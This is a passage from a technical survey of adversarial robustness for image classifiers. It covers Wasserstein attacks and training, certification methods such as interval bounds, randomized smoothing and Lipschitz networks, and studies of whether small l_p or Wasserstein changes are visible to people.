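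Finding the best plan for a linear loss also reduces to finding a single penalty rate for moving brightness, but that rate may not determine the plan. Wu and colleagues give an example with two pixels, the first with brightness 1 and the second with 0, and a budget of 0.5. The best plan moves half the brightness. At the correct rate, however, the penalty exactly cancels the gain from moving brightness, so moving none, half or all of it scores the same, even though moving all of it would use twice the budget.

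They resolve such ties with a small entropy term, which makes the best plan unique. This term has the same form as the one in projected Sinkhorn, but here it can be very weak without slowing the algorithm. Each round of the Frank–Wolfe search for the Lagrange multiplier runs two to three times as fast as a round of dual projection. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a round of dual projection is five to seven times as fast as a round of projected Sinkhorn.

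### Keeping pixel values valid

Neither attack enforces the upper limit of 1 on pixel values during its search. On MNIST at a budget of 0.5, dual projection produced values as high as 4.1, and in the worst digit about 16% of the mass was above the limit.

Wu and colleagues fix this with one more projection at the end of the attack, which adds the constraint that each column of the transport plan sums to at most 1. Each destination pixel gets its own Lagrange multiplier, which penalizes brightness above that limit. The algorithm alternates between bisection on the multiplier for the transport budget and gradient steps on the pixel multipliers. It is too slow to run at every step of the attack.

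The correction makes the attacks weaker, especially on MNIST, where many pixels are already white. At a radius of 0.1, a standard MNIST network's accuracy under attack was 42.6% before the correction and 63.4% after it. The corrected images are valid, so the second figure is the one to use. A search that respected the limit on pixel values throughout might find more errors.

### How far the scores fell

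This table gives the accuracy (%) of a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.8%. Projected Sinkhorn originally used γ = 1/3000, and the tuned version uses γ = 1/10000. Halving the tuned value led to numerical errors.

| Attack | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.003 | ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, original | 93.0 | 89.5 | 85.7 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, tuned | 89.9 | 78.3 | 65.6 |
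| Frank–Wolfe | 33.5 | 7.2 | 3.7 |
| Dual projection | 30.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |

Wong and colleagues needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce a standard network's accuracy to 3%. Dual projection reduced it almost as far with a twentieth of that radius. The older attack also had an advantage in this comparison, because Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to correct its images and so allowed them to exceed the pixel limit.

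In what were described as the first Wasserstein attacks on ImageNet, a budget of 0.005 cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 72% to 7%. The tuned older attack left it at 38.1% with the same budget. The test used only 100 images, so the exact scores are less certain than the large gap between the two attacks.

### Why the perturbations seemed to follow shapes

The entropy term also explains why the perturbations that Wong and colleagues found traced the outlines of objects. When the term is strong, it spreads each pixel's brightness almost evenly across the pixel and its neighbours. In a flat region, each pixel receives about as much as it loses, so its brightness barely changes. At an edge, the exchange is unequal. If a pixel of brightness 0.9 and a neighbour of brightness 0.1 each send a tenth of their brightness to the other, the brighter pixel loses 0.09 and gains 0.01, so it dims by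 0.08 and the darker one brightens by 0.08. Across the whole image, these exchanges produce a slight blur, and the perturbation, which is the difference between the blurred image and the original, is concentrated at the edges.

In the Frank–Wolfe attack with γ at 0.001, the perturbations were sparse and had no recognisable shape. With γ at 10, outlines appeared, and on ImageNet the perturbations showed the faces of dogs. The accurate attacks therefore provide no evidence that a Wasserstein budget directs perturbations towards the content of an image.

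### Training on the stronger attacks

Adversarial training with a weak attack also produces a weak defense, because the network learns to resist only the perturbations the attack finds. Wu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on their Frank–Wolfe attack at a radius of 0.005 and compared it with the network that Wong and colleagues had released. All scores are percentages at radius 0.005.

| Training | Clean | Projected Sinkhorn, original | Projected Sinkhorn, tuned | Frank–Wolfe | Dual projection |
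|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.8 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| On projected Sinkhorn | 81.7 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 41.2 | 42.2 |
| On Frank–Wolfe | 82.6 | 81.8 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 56.8 |

Measured by the lowest score in each row, robust accuracy rose from 41.2% to 56.8% with training on the stronger attack, and clean accuracy improved slightly. The older network had trained at radii from 0.01 to 0.38, all larger than the 0.005 used in this test. The larger radii helped little when the attack explored only a small part of the ball. Under the original attack, the undefended network scored higher than both defended ones.

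The older defence did even worse on MNIST. Under a dual projection attack at a radius of 0.1, the defended network had 1.1% accuracy and the undefended one had 63.4%, so the training had made the network much easier to attack. Wu and colleagues think it had overfitted to the projected Sinkhorn attack, under which it scored 95%. Their own MNIST network, trained at a radius of 0.3, kept 92.5% accuracy at 0.1 and 59.7% at 0.5. Training collapsed when they tried a radius of 0.4 or 0.5.

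One of their results shows an attack failing. Against the older MNIST defence, accuracy under Frank–Wolfe rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5, but true robust accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. Without the final pixel correction, accuracy fell steadily to zero, so the correction was undoing the attack. Dual projection with the same correction left the network at 0.6% accuracy.

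Hu and colleagues also retrained on their stronger attack. At a table value of 100, their CIFAR-10 network scored 52%, compared with 20% for the older defence. Its score fell to about 43% at 200 and stayed there up to 1600, which is a radius of at least 0.5, a hundred times the radius Wu and colleagues allowed. It is hard to believe that 43% of images withstand every change within that budget, and a flat curve is a common sign that an attack has stopped making progress. Neither group tested the other's network, so it is unclear which defence is better.

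### No standard benchmark

There appears to be no equivalent of AutoAttack, and no public leaderboard, for Wasserstein attacks on single images. Croce and colleagues rank networks on RobustBench under l_inf and l_2 attacks and common corruptions. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tested 16 defended networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. Their leaderboard covers three l_p norms, elastic distortion, two attacks on JPEG compression, recolouring, small spatial shifts and a learned measure of visual similarity, but no attack with a Wasserstein budget.

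Two later papers, *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, don't update these results, because they use the Wasserstein ball around a whole dataset. The second reports that one network for CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, scores 39.4% under an attack that may change every image by up to 8/255 in l_inf, but 1.9% when the attack only has to keep the average change within 8/255. Neither number can be compared with the 56.8% of Wu and colleagues.

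The best available test of a new Wasserstein defence is therefore to run the attacks from 2020, preferably at several radii to check whether accuracy flattens or rises as the radius grows. Those attacks all follow gradients, so a defence that masks its gradients could still get a high score. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients, to catch such defences, but none of the 2020 attacks can do this.

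## What a certificate proves

A failed attack leaves open whether a better one would succeed. A certificate settles the matter for one image: it is a proof that the classifier gives the same label to every image in the perturbation set, including those that no attack has tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which someone has found such a proof. For any one classifier and budget,

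certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show why the lower bound is useful in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They attacked an image of a handwritten 8 at an l_inf budget of 0.1, using 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts. The network still classified the worst image that PGD found as an 8, but an exhaustive search found an image in the same ball that the network classified as a 2.

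One MNIST network scored 97.89% under PGD at this budget, and verification proved robustness for 97.77% of the test images. An adversarially trained network scored higher under PGD, at 98.66%, but verification could not prove anything useful about it within the time limit. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but these results are not enough to tell.

Proof methods are either complete or incomplete. A complete verifier either proves that no image in the set changes the label or finds one that does, but in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. An incomplete verifier is faster because it works with a simpler set that contains every output the network could produce for those images. It sometimes fails to certify an image on which the network is robust, so a missing certificate is not evidence of an error.

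### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest incomplete method follows a range of values through the network instead of a single image. For an l_inf budget it works like this:

1. Each pixel value x_i becomes the range from x_i − ε to x_i + ε.
2. At a layer of weighted sums, with weights W and offsets b, the centres μ and half-widths r of the ranges become W·μ + b and |W|·r, where |W| is W without its minus signs.
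3. At a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the method applies the same replacement to both ends of each range.
4. At the output, the image gets a certificate if the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class.

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, and it is easy to do by hand for a toy network. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.6 and 0.3. The network computes their sum and their difference, applies a ReLU to each, and adds the results to get the score of class A. Class B always scores 0.9.

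| Range | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Second pixel | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Difference | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Score of A | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.8 to 1.6 |

At a budget of 0.05, A always beats B, so the interval method certifies the image. At 0.1 it can't, because its range for A's score extends down to 0.8. No allowed image produces that score, because the sum is lowest when the second pixel is dark and the difference is lowest when that pixel is bright. The method bounds the sum and the difference separately, as if they did not depend on the same pixel. A's score is twice the first pixel's value, so A wins at every budget below 0.15, but the interval method can prove this only below 0.075.

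In a deep network the lost connections accumulate from layer to layer, and an ordinary network's final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues tightened the ranges by training the network on a loss computed from the worst scores in them, while slowly raising ε from zero. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, intervals alone certified 31.56% of the test images, and a much slower method that began with a complete verifier raised this only to 32.04%. At 2/255 the difference was larger, 44.12% against 50.02%.

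Training a network for certification makes it less accurate. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, at a budget of only 1/255, Gowal and colleagues certified a network on 6.13% of the images. The same network labelled 16% of the unaltered images correctly. An adversarially trained network labelled 30% correctly under PGD attack, but with no certificate.

Later training methods are meant to recover some of that accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes the usual approach now, which is to train on a mix of two estimates of the worst-case loss. The estimate from PGD is too low, since PGD may miss the worst image, and the estimate from interval bounds is too high. Training on the mix produces a better network than training on interval bounds alone, but the mix is not a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss, so a verifier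 has to check the finished network. Surprisingly, bounds tighter than intervals tend to make training worse, which De Palma attributes to the looser bounds being smoother and so easier to train on.

De Palma also trains the network to match the internal features of an adversarially trained one. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) matches the adversarially trained network's class probabilities instead, and reports up to 5.4 points more certified accuracy than matching features. Both papers aim to narrow the gap between certified and adversarially trained networks, and neither describes it as closed.

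### Randomised smoothing

The second route changes the classifier by turning any network f into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g makes many noisy copies by adding random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can only slightly change how often f returns each label.

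Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how much. If f gives the leading class to a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half, then g returns that class for every change with an l_2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is how many standard deviations above the mean a point must be for a fraction p of a normal distribution to lie below it. It is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at p = 0.9 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99.

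The proof imagines the worst network that could have produced the observed vote. For a given change δ, that network splits the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Moving the image by δ then moves the whole cloud of noisy copies straight towards the boundary, and the leading class's share falls from p to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − length of δ / σ )

In the worst case, the top class's share of the votes under random noise stays above one half as long as the l_2 norm of the perturbation δ is less than R. No network f with the same vote share p at the original input loses votes faster, so the smoothed prediction cannot change within that radius. If p is all we know about f, no larger l_2 ball can be guaranteed safe.

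In practice, p has to be estimated from a sample. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, uses the usual settings on CIFAR-10, with σ = 0.25, 100 noisy copies to guess the leading class and 10,000 more to estimate its share. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 votes are for "frog". At 99.9% confidence, the true share is at least about 0.89, and Φ⁻¹(0.89) is about 1.23. The certified radius is therefore 0.25 × 1.23, or about 0.31. To reach the usual l_2 budget of 0.5, the lower bound on p would have to be about 0.977.

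The noise is far larger than the change it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical l_2 length of about 14, which is about 45 times the radius of 0.31. A network trained only on clean images tends to misclassify noisy ones, so researchers usually train f on noisy copies. More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image, which lowers accuracy at small radii.

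Sampling also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the true share could be slightly below 1, so the largest radius these settings can certify is about 0.80. Ten times as many copies raise it only to about 0.95. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

The confidence level applies to each image separately. At 99.9%, up to ten certificates in a test set of 10,000 images could be wrong on average. That hardly affects the published accuracy figures, but the guarantee is weaker than the one from interval bounds.

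A randomized smoothing certificate covers the vote over all possible noise, but a deployed system estimates that vote from a sample of noisy copies and abstains if the result is too close. An attacker who stays inside the certified radius can't change the true winner but can push its share of the vote close to one half, so that the system often abstains. On unaltered ImageNet images, Cohen and colleagues found abstention rates of 12% with 100 noisy copies per image and 1% with 10,000.

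In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the noisy runs by approximating the network with a linear function near the image, deriving a distribution of class probabilities from it, and sampling the votes from that distribution. On small devices this was up to 494 times as fast. They offer a theoretical argument that the certificates remain valid, but I would treat their certified figures with caution because the confidence bound covers chance in sampling from the approximation, not the approximation's error. A linear approximation is most trustworthy when the noise is small, which noise of length 14 is not.

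### Limiting how fast the scores can change

A third kind of certificate uses a bound on how quickly the network's scores can change. If the lead of the predicted class can change by at most L, a Lipschitz constant, for each unit of l_2 distance, then a lead of m can't disappear within a distance of m/L. Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives a valid L for the whole network, but it is usually too large to be useful. Twenty layers that can each double a change give an L of about a million, even if no image produces the worst case at every layer.

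Researchers build networks whose layers can't increase the distance between two inputs. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses matrices that rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, combines them with shifts and absolute values, and scales the design to two billion parameters. Computing the certificate takes one run of the network and involves no randomness.

For a certificate, the limit has to hold everywhere in the ball. Khan and colleagues train their networks to satisfy such a limit at randomly sampled points near the training images, but it may not hold between those points, so the networks' robustness counts as empirical.

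### Certified accuracy beside accuracy under attack

The table gives certified accuracy for LipNeXt and for the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, in per cent.

| Dataset | Classifier | l_2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.28 | 92.7 | 68.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.42 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
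| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67 | 49 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57 | 37 |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, 2019 | 3 | 44 | 12 |

The CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra synthetic images, has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a budget of 0.42, so its certified accuracy at the customary 0.5 can't be higher than that. Bai and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 75.8% under AutoAttack at 0.5 for leading CIFAR-10 networks, which is at least 20 points higher. These are different networks, and the gap doesn't show how much of the 75.8% a stronger attack could remove.

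On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers from 2019 still certify a larger share of test images than LipNeXt. They certified 49% at a radius of 0.5, so they would certify at least 49% at the smaller radius of 0.14, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. At a radius of 1, they certified 37% and LipNeXt 22.4%. Cohen and colleagues used only 500 test images, but sampling error is too small to explain either difference. LipNeXt is faster, and its proofs have no failure rate.

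The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack looks larger for l_inf. The leading CIFAR-10 network scores 73.71% under attack at 8/255, while Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% in 2018. That certified figure is old, but l_2 certificates are no substitute for a newer one. LipNeXt's l_2 radius of 0.14 on ImageNet, converted to l_inf, guarantees less than a tenth of one 8-bit step, and the customary ImageNet budget is four steps.

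### Why intervals fail for a Wasserstein ball

The ranges of the input values describe the perturbation set exactly for an l_inf budget. When Wong and colleagues proposed the Wasserstein threat model, they pointed out that such ranges give almost no information about its perturbation set.

For a CIFAR-10 image with a total mass of 1,444, a budget of 0.005 lets the attacker move about 7.2 units of brightness by one pixel. Emptying a fully bright pixel into its neighbours uses 1 unit, as does filling a black pixel from bright enough neighbours. The attacker can make either change at nearly any pixel, so nearly every pixel's range runs from 0 to 1. The budget is too small to change all of these pixels at once, but separate ranges for each pixel don't capture that limit. Interval bound propagation therefore has to allow for almost every possible image, and could certify the prediction only if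 the classifier gives nearly all of them the same label.

The budget would have to shrink to about 0.00002 to keep every range within 8/255 of the original value. An l_1 budget of 12 has the same problem, because any single value can cover its full range.

### Wasserstein smoothing

Levine and Feizi avoided the problem by adding noise to the movement of brightness between pixels instead of to the pixels themselves. They describe a change to an image with one number for each pair of neighbouring pixels, the net brightness that flows between them. The number is positive for flow to the right or down and negative for flow to the left or up. A pixel's new brightness is its old brightness plus what flows in, minus what flows out. One CIFAR-10 colour channel needs 1,984 of these numbers, compared with about a million entries in a full transport plan.

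The l_1 size of a flow is the total amount that crosses all the borders. Many flows can produce the same change, since brightness that circulates around a block of pixels alters nothing. The smallest of them has an l_1 size equal to the Wasserstein distance in horizontal plus vertical steps. The argument runs in both directions:

- Any transport plan can follow the grid. A unit that moves three pixels right and two down crosses five borders and adds five to the flow, which is also its cost. Where two moves cross a border in opposite directions they cancel, so the flow can only be smaller than the plan's cost.
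- Any flow, once its loops are gone, splits into paths from pixels that lose brightness to pixels that gain it. No path is shorter than the distance between its ends, so the flow can't be smaller than the cost of the cheapest plan.

A Wasserstein ball has thus become an l_1 ball of flows, and a smoothing certificate for l_1 already existed. It uses Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise. Levine and Feizi add independent Laplace noise with standard deviation σ to every flow, apply the noisy flows to the image, and let the network vote on many such copies. If the leading class has a share of at least p, the certified radius is

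ρ = (σ/4) · ln( p / (1 − p) )

The 4 includes a factor of √2 that converts the result to straight-line distance. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 0.0115.

The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half the test images have a correct and certified label. With noise added to the flows between pixels, the best median on MNIST was 0.0132. Adding Laplace noise directly to the pixels, and using the fact that l_1 distance is at most twice the Wasserstein distance, gave 0.0062. The two medians differ by a factor of about 2.1, and the conversion from l_1 accounts for only a factor of √2. The rest arises because flow noise distorts the image less. In a square patch of k by k pixels, flows inside the patch don't change its total brightness, so only noise on flows across its edge affects the total. The variance of the total is 4kσ² with noise on the flows and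 k²σ² with noise on the pixels. At σ = 0.01, the underlying network labelled 95% of the images correctly with flow noise and 89% with pixel noise.

On CIFAR-10, the best median certified radius was 0.000223, with 77.6% accuracy on unaltered images. If the radius is relative to the total mass of 1,444, it lets an attacker move about 0.32 units of brightness by one pixel. This is less than a third of one fully lit colour value, in an image with 3,072 values. The radius is about 1/22 of the 0.005 budget in the attacks by Wu and colleagues. Random noise of one 8-bit step moves an image more than ten times as far as the radius allows.

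The smoothed MNIST classifier withstood attack up to a median radius about a hundred times the certified one. Levine and Feizi concluded that both certificates and attacks needed work, and their conclusion about attacks looks right in hindsight. They used the original attack of Wong and colleagues, which left much of its budget unused, so a stronger attack would probably close part of the gap by lowering the median radius measured under attack.

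### The scope of the guarantee

A certificate proves that one classifier's prediction is constant within a given radius of one image, under one distance metric. With randomized smoothing, the certificate holds at a stated confidence and covers the smoothed classifier, which returns the class the underlying network predicts most often on noisy copies of the image. It does not apply if the network is used directly, without the noise and the vote.

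A certificate can be valid even when the prediction is wrong. A classifier that answers "frog" to every image can be certified for every image at any radius, although its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10%. Certified accuracy counts only images that are classified correctly but, like robust accuracy, relies on the assumption that the original label is right for every other image in the ball.

Computing a certificate doesn't require the correct label, so a system can compute one for each photograph it receives, including one that an attacker may have altered. Suppose the received image has a certified radius of 0.5 and the attacker moved it by less than that. The original then lies inside the ball of that radius around the received image, so the alteration didn't change the classifier's label. That label may still have been wrong from the start, and the system can't rule out that the attacker moved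 the image by more than 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues instead certify that their detector, which rejects suspicious images, will reject any altered image within the budget that changes the prediction. The detector may also reject many harmless images. In tests on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it rejected all successful attack images, but the researchers could certify the rejection for only 62% to 82% of them.

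A certificate gives no information about images outside the certified ball. The classifier may misclassify an image just beyond the radius, or it may be robust much further out than the method could prove. The same is true of balls defined by other distances, except those that the certified ball contains.

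## Does a small distance mean an invisible change?

Researchers often call a change imperceptible because its l_p norm is small. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used an l_p norm in their attacks. A fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because other papers had, and the rest gave no justification.

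### The argument from a threshold

The inference needs three premises:

1. One distance, the same for all images, ranks changes by how visible they are.
2. Every image has a threshold on that distance. Below it no viewer notices the change, and from there upwards every viewer does.
3. The budget ε is below the threshold.

Psychologists call this threshold a just-noticeable difference. Real viewers differ in sensitivity, so the second premise can't be literally true, and Sen and colleagues replace "every viewer" with an imaginary viewer of median sensitivity. They also let the threshold vary from image to image, so the argument still holds if changes to a panda are harder to spot than changes to a cat.

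Even in this weaker form, the first two premises imply that, for any one image, all the changes a viewer can only just notice are the same distance from the original. Testing this prediction does not require knowing the threshold.

If an attacker changes s values in an image by the same amount a and leaves the rest alone, the l_p size of the change is (s · a^p)^(1/p), or a · s^(1/p), wherever those values are in the image. If l_p size determined visibility, two changes that alter equally many values should therefore become noticeable at the same a. This prediction is the same for every p, so it tests all l_p norms at once.

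### The arrow-key experiment

Sen and colleagues took 299-by-299-pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, all familiar from earlier attack papers, and changed each in ten directions. Eight of these directions altered between one and all 268,203 pixel values by equal amounts, in various places and colours. The other two followed the fast gradient sign method and PGD.

Viewers started with the original and pressed an arrow key to strengthen the change one step at a time, stopping when the picture first looked different. They could step back to the original to compare, and in the eight equal-amount directions they could give up if they had seen nothing by 128 grey levels, half the 8-bit range. Sen and colleagues kept 42 of the 68 online participants and excluded the rest for failing at least one of four check trials. In those trials, heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20, and an attentive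 viewer would have stopped within two steps of it.

The table gives the median change, in grey levels on the 0–255 scale, at which viewers stopped.

| Photograph | Values changed | Noticed at |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 288 red values at random places | 62 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | 288 red values at random places | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 random pixels (288 values) | 31 |
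| Panda | A central square of 101 by 101 pixels (30,603 values) | 6 |
| Panda | The whole picture (268,203 values) | 9.5 |

The two cat results alone refute the prediction. At 50 grey levels, most viewers had noticed the change around the eyes but not the scattered one, although the two changes are the same size in every l_p norm. A difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p about 0.00001). The first two panda rows also contradict the prediction, but there the changes differ in colour rather than position.

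The last two rows show that, at 8 grey levels, most viewers saw the altered square but not the altered whole picture, even though the whole-picture change is equally large in l_inf, three times as large in l_2 and nearly nine times as large in l_1. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edges of the square stood out against the black and white fur.

They rejected three other measures in the same way:

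- Structural similarity, an older formula that compares brightness, contrast and local pattern, gave different values for just-noticeable changes to the panda.
- The distance between the features that an ImageNet network computes in its last hidden layer had a median of 1.8 for scattered red values on the macaw and 13.6 for the PGD change.
- Earth mover's distance also failed, but their formula treats an image as a histogram over the number line. It doesn't measure movement between pixel positions, so this result says little about the Wasserstein threat model.

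A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee an invisible change either. Moving a unit of brightness by one pixel counts the same toward the distance in a clear sky as in gravel, but the change is much easier to see in the sky.

Sen and colleagues also found that, of the measures they compared, the l_3 norm, which is rarely used for attacks, came closest to being constant across all the just-noticeable images. Its values still varied a good deal.

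Three photographs are a small sample, but one clear exception is enough to refute a general rule. The sample size matters more for the l_3 result, which could change with other pictures. Viewers also knew that a change was coming and could look back at the original. Someone who sees only the altered image would probably notice less, so these thresholds are likely lower than they would be in real use.

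### Both kinds of failure at the usual budgets

The experiment tested the first two premises, but its results are also relevant to the third. On the panda, viewers stopped at a median l_1 size of 1,068,581 for the fast gradient sign change. Spread over 268,203 values, that is about 4 grey levels per value, which matches the customary l_inf budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. About half of these viewers had noticed the noise by the time it reached that budget. The noise in the famous panda picture was far weaker, at about one level.

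The usual l_2 budget of 3 is also close to the size at which viewers noticed a change. They noticed the PGD change to the macaw image at a median l_2 distance of 4.1, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale. On a 224 by 224 pixel crop, the same visible change would have an l_2 distance of about 3.1.

Viewers missed changes well outside the budgets. When the whole macaw picture was altered by equal amounts, which mostly lowers its contrast, the median viewer noticed only once the change reached an l_2 length of 17.3, equivalent to about 12.9 on the smaller crop. Many viewers never noticed when one red value changed by 128 levels, sixteen times the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

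A survey in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) fits these thresholds. People almost always missed the weakest attacks but noticed those at roughly 4/255 to 8/255 with some consistency. The usual l_inf budgets therefore seem to be close to the point where noise-like attacks become visible, and whether a particular attack is visible depends on the picture and the pattern.

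Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) deliberately went far outside the budgets in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*. One of their attacks recolours parts of a photograph with a network trained to colour black-and-white pictures, and another adds texture from a second photograph. They showed online workers an altered image and its original for three seconds and asked which was realistic. A score of 0.5 means workers chose the altered image as often as the original.

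| Attack | Average l_inf | l_2, on the study's scale | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0.051 | 0.030 | 0.497 |
| Strong noise | 0.21 | 0.118 | 0.355 |
| Stronger noise | 0.347 | 0.119 | 0.332 |
| Texture | 0.198 | 0.041 | 0.433 |
| Colour | 0.425 | 0.059 | 0.476 |

The recoloured images passed as real almost half the time with an l_inf change of 0.425, fourteen times 8/255. The contrast with noise is weaker than the l_inf values alone suggest, because the strong noise was about twice as large as the colour change in l_2. The workers were also judging realism, and a car can look real even when its colour has plainly changed.

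### What makes a change easy to see

Whether a change is visible depends on its surroundings. A shift of 8 grey levels stands out in a clear sky, where neighbouring pixels barely differ, but goes unnoticed in gravel, where they already differ by much more.

The visibility of a change depends partly on its pattern, because the eye blurs fine detail. An 8-level checkerboard of single pixels nearly averages out at a normal viewing distance. Brightening one half of a grey picture and darkening the other by the same amount leaves an edge down the middle, even though the two changes have the same l_p norm for every p. Bhattad and colleagues' colour changes avoid such edges because the colouring network keeps colours smooth within an object and stops at its outline.

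A CIFAR-10 image at its original size is about 8 millimetres wide on an ordinary monitor, too small to inspect closely. Enlarging it makes the altered pixels easier to see but does not change ε.

**Time and motivation.** Gilmer and colleagues point out that whether people can tell two images apart depends on how long they have to decide and whether they are trying to find a difference. They argue that raising or lowering ε doesn't solve this, because the images exactly ε away from a photograph include some that look obviously different from it and others that people need a long time to distinguish from it.

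Even at a fixed budget, how suspicious an altered image looks can depend on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) studies attacks on models that describe images in words, but its altered images are ordinary l_inf ones. In its user study, ten people looked at 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all with a budget of 16 grey levels. The researchers told them that half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most suspicious. The participants picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to pick exactly half, these figures rank the attacks but don't give detection rates.

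A second test mixed 25 altered images with 25 clean ones. People flagged 42% of the altered images at a budget of 16 and 27.4% at a budget of 8. They also made more mistakes on the clean images at the lower budget, which suggests they were often guessing.

### Asking people what the picture shows

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked 399 people to choose the right label for thumbnails from MNIST or CIFAR-10. Different groups saw the originals, images altered to fool a network, and images altered to mislead both the network and people. If two groups disagree about what a picture shows, the two versions they saw can't look alike.

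On MNIST, a member of the team made the third set by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average. On CIFAR-10, gradient attacks within the same budget produced both altered sets, one favouring high structural similarity to the original and the other low. The table shows how often people chose the correct label.

| Norm and budget | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
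|---|---|---|---|
| l_0, 4% to 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| l_2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| l_inf, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

In the l_2 row, both altered sets were exactly 6 away from the originals, yet people recognised one far more often than the other. This is strong evidence against the norm as a measure of similarity, but weak evidence about today's budgets, because 6 is twelve times the usual l_2 budget and the 0.1 used for l_inf is over three times the usual one. Sharif and colleagues took 0.1 from Goodfellow and colleagues, whose ε was on a different pixel scale. Sharif and colleagues also concede that fooling people may be impossible at lower budgets.

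People can notice a change to an image that is far too small to make them mistake a frog for a truck, so Sen and colleagues measured whether people noticed the changes. If people correctly label images altered to fool the network, that doesn't show that the changes were invisible.

### Small changes that shift people's choices

A change may also influence people without their noticing it. Research on this began in 2018, when Elsayed and colleagues used neural networks to make attack images. People labelled these images less accurately when they saw them only briefly and had to answer fast. The changes generally didn't reduce accuracy when people had enough time.

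Later work found effects without the time pressure. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), online participants sorted altered photographs into nine categories. Low-norm changes made with adversarially trained networks, without any data from people, strongly disrupted participants' choices. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that subtle changes made to mislead networks also affect people, though a viewer might dismiss the changes as a flaw in the image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images from common attacks fool people outright, so that the original label no longer fits.

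One possible reason is that the changes contain structure people can recognise. When the researchers behind *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes that different networks produced for one image, recognisable features emerged, and the parts along the object's contours did most of the damage to classifiers. (The outlines in early Wasserstein attacks had a different cause, the entropy term in the search.)

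People are still harder to fool than an undefended network. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) explains that to be as easy to fool, people would have to see whatever the attacker chose, such as a crocodile, after a small change to any picture, say of bananas. The shifts in people's choices fall well short of that, but they undermine the idea that a low-norm change has no effect on human vision.

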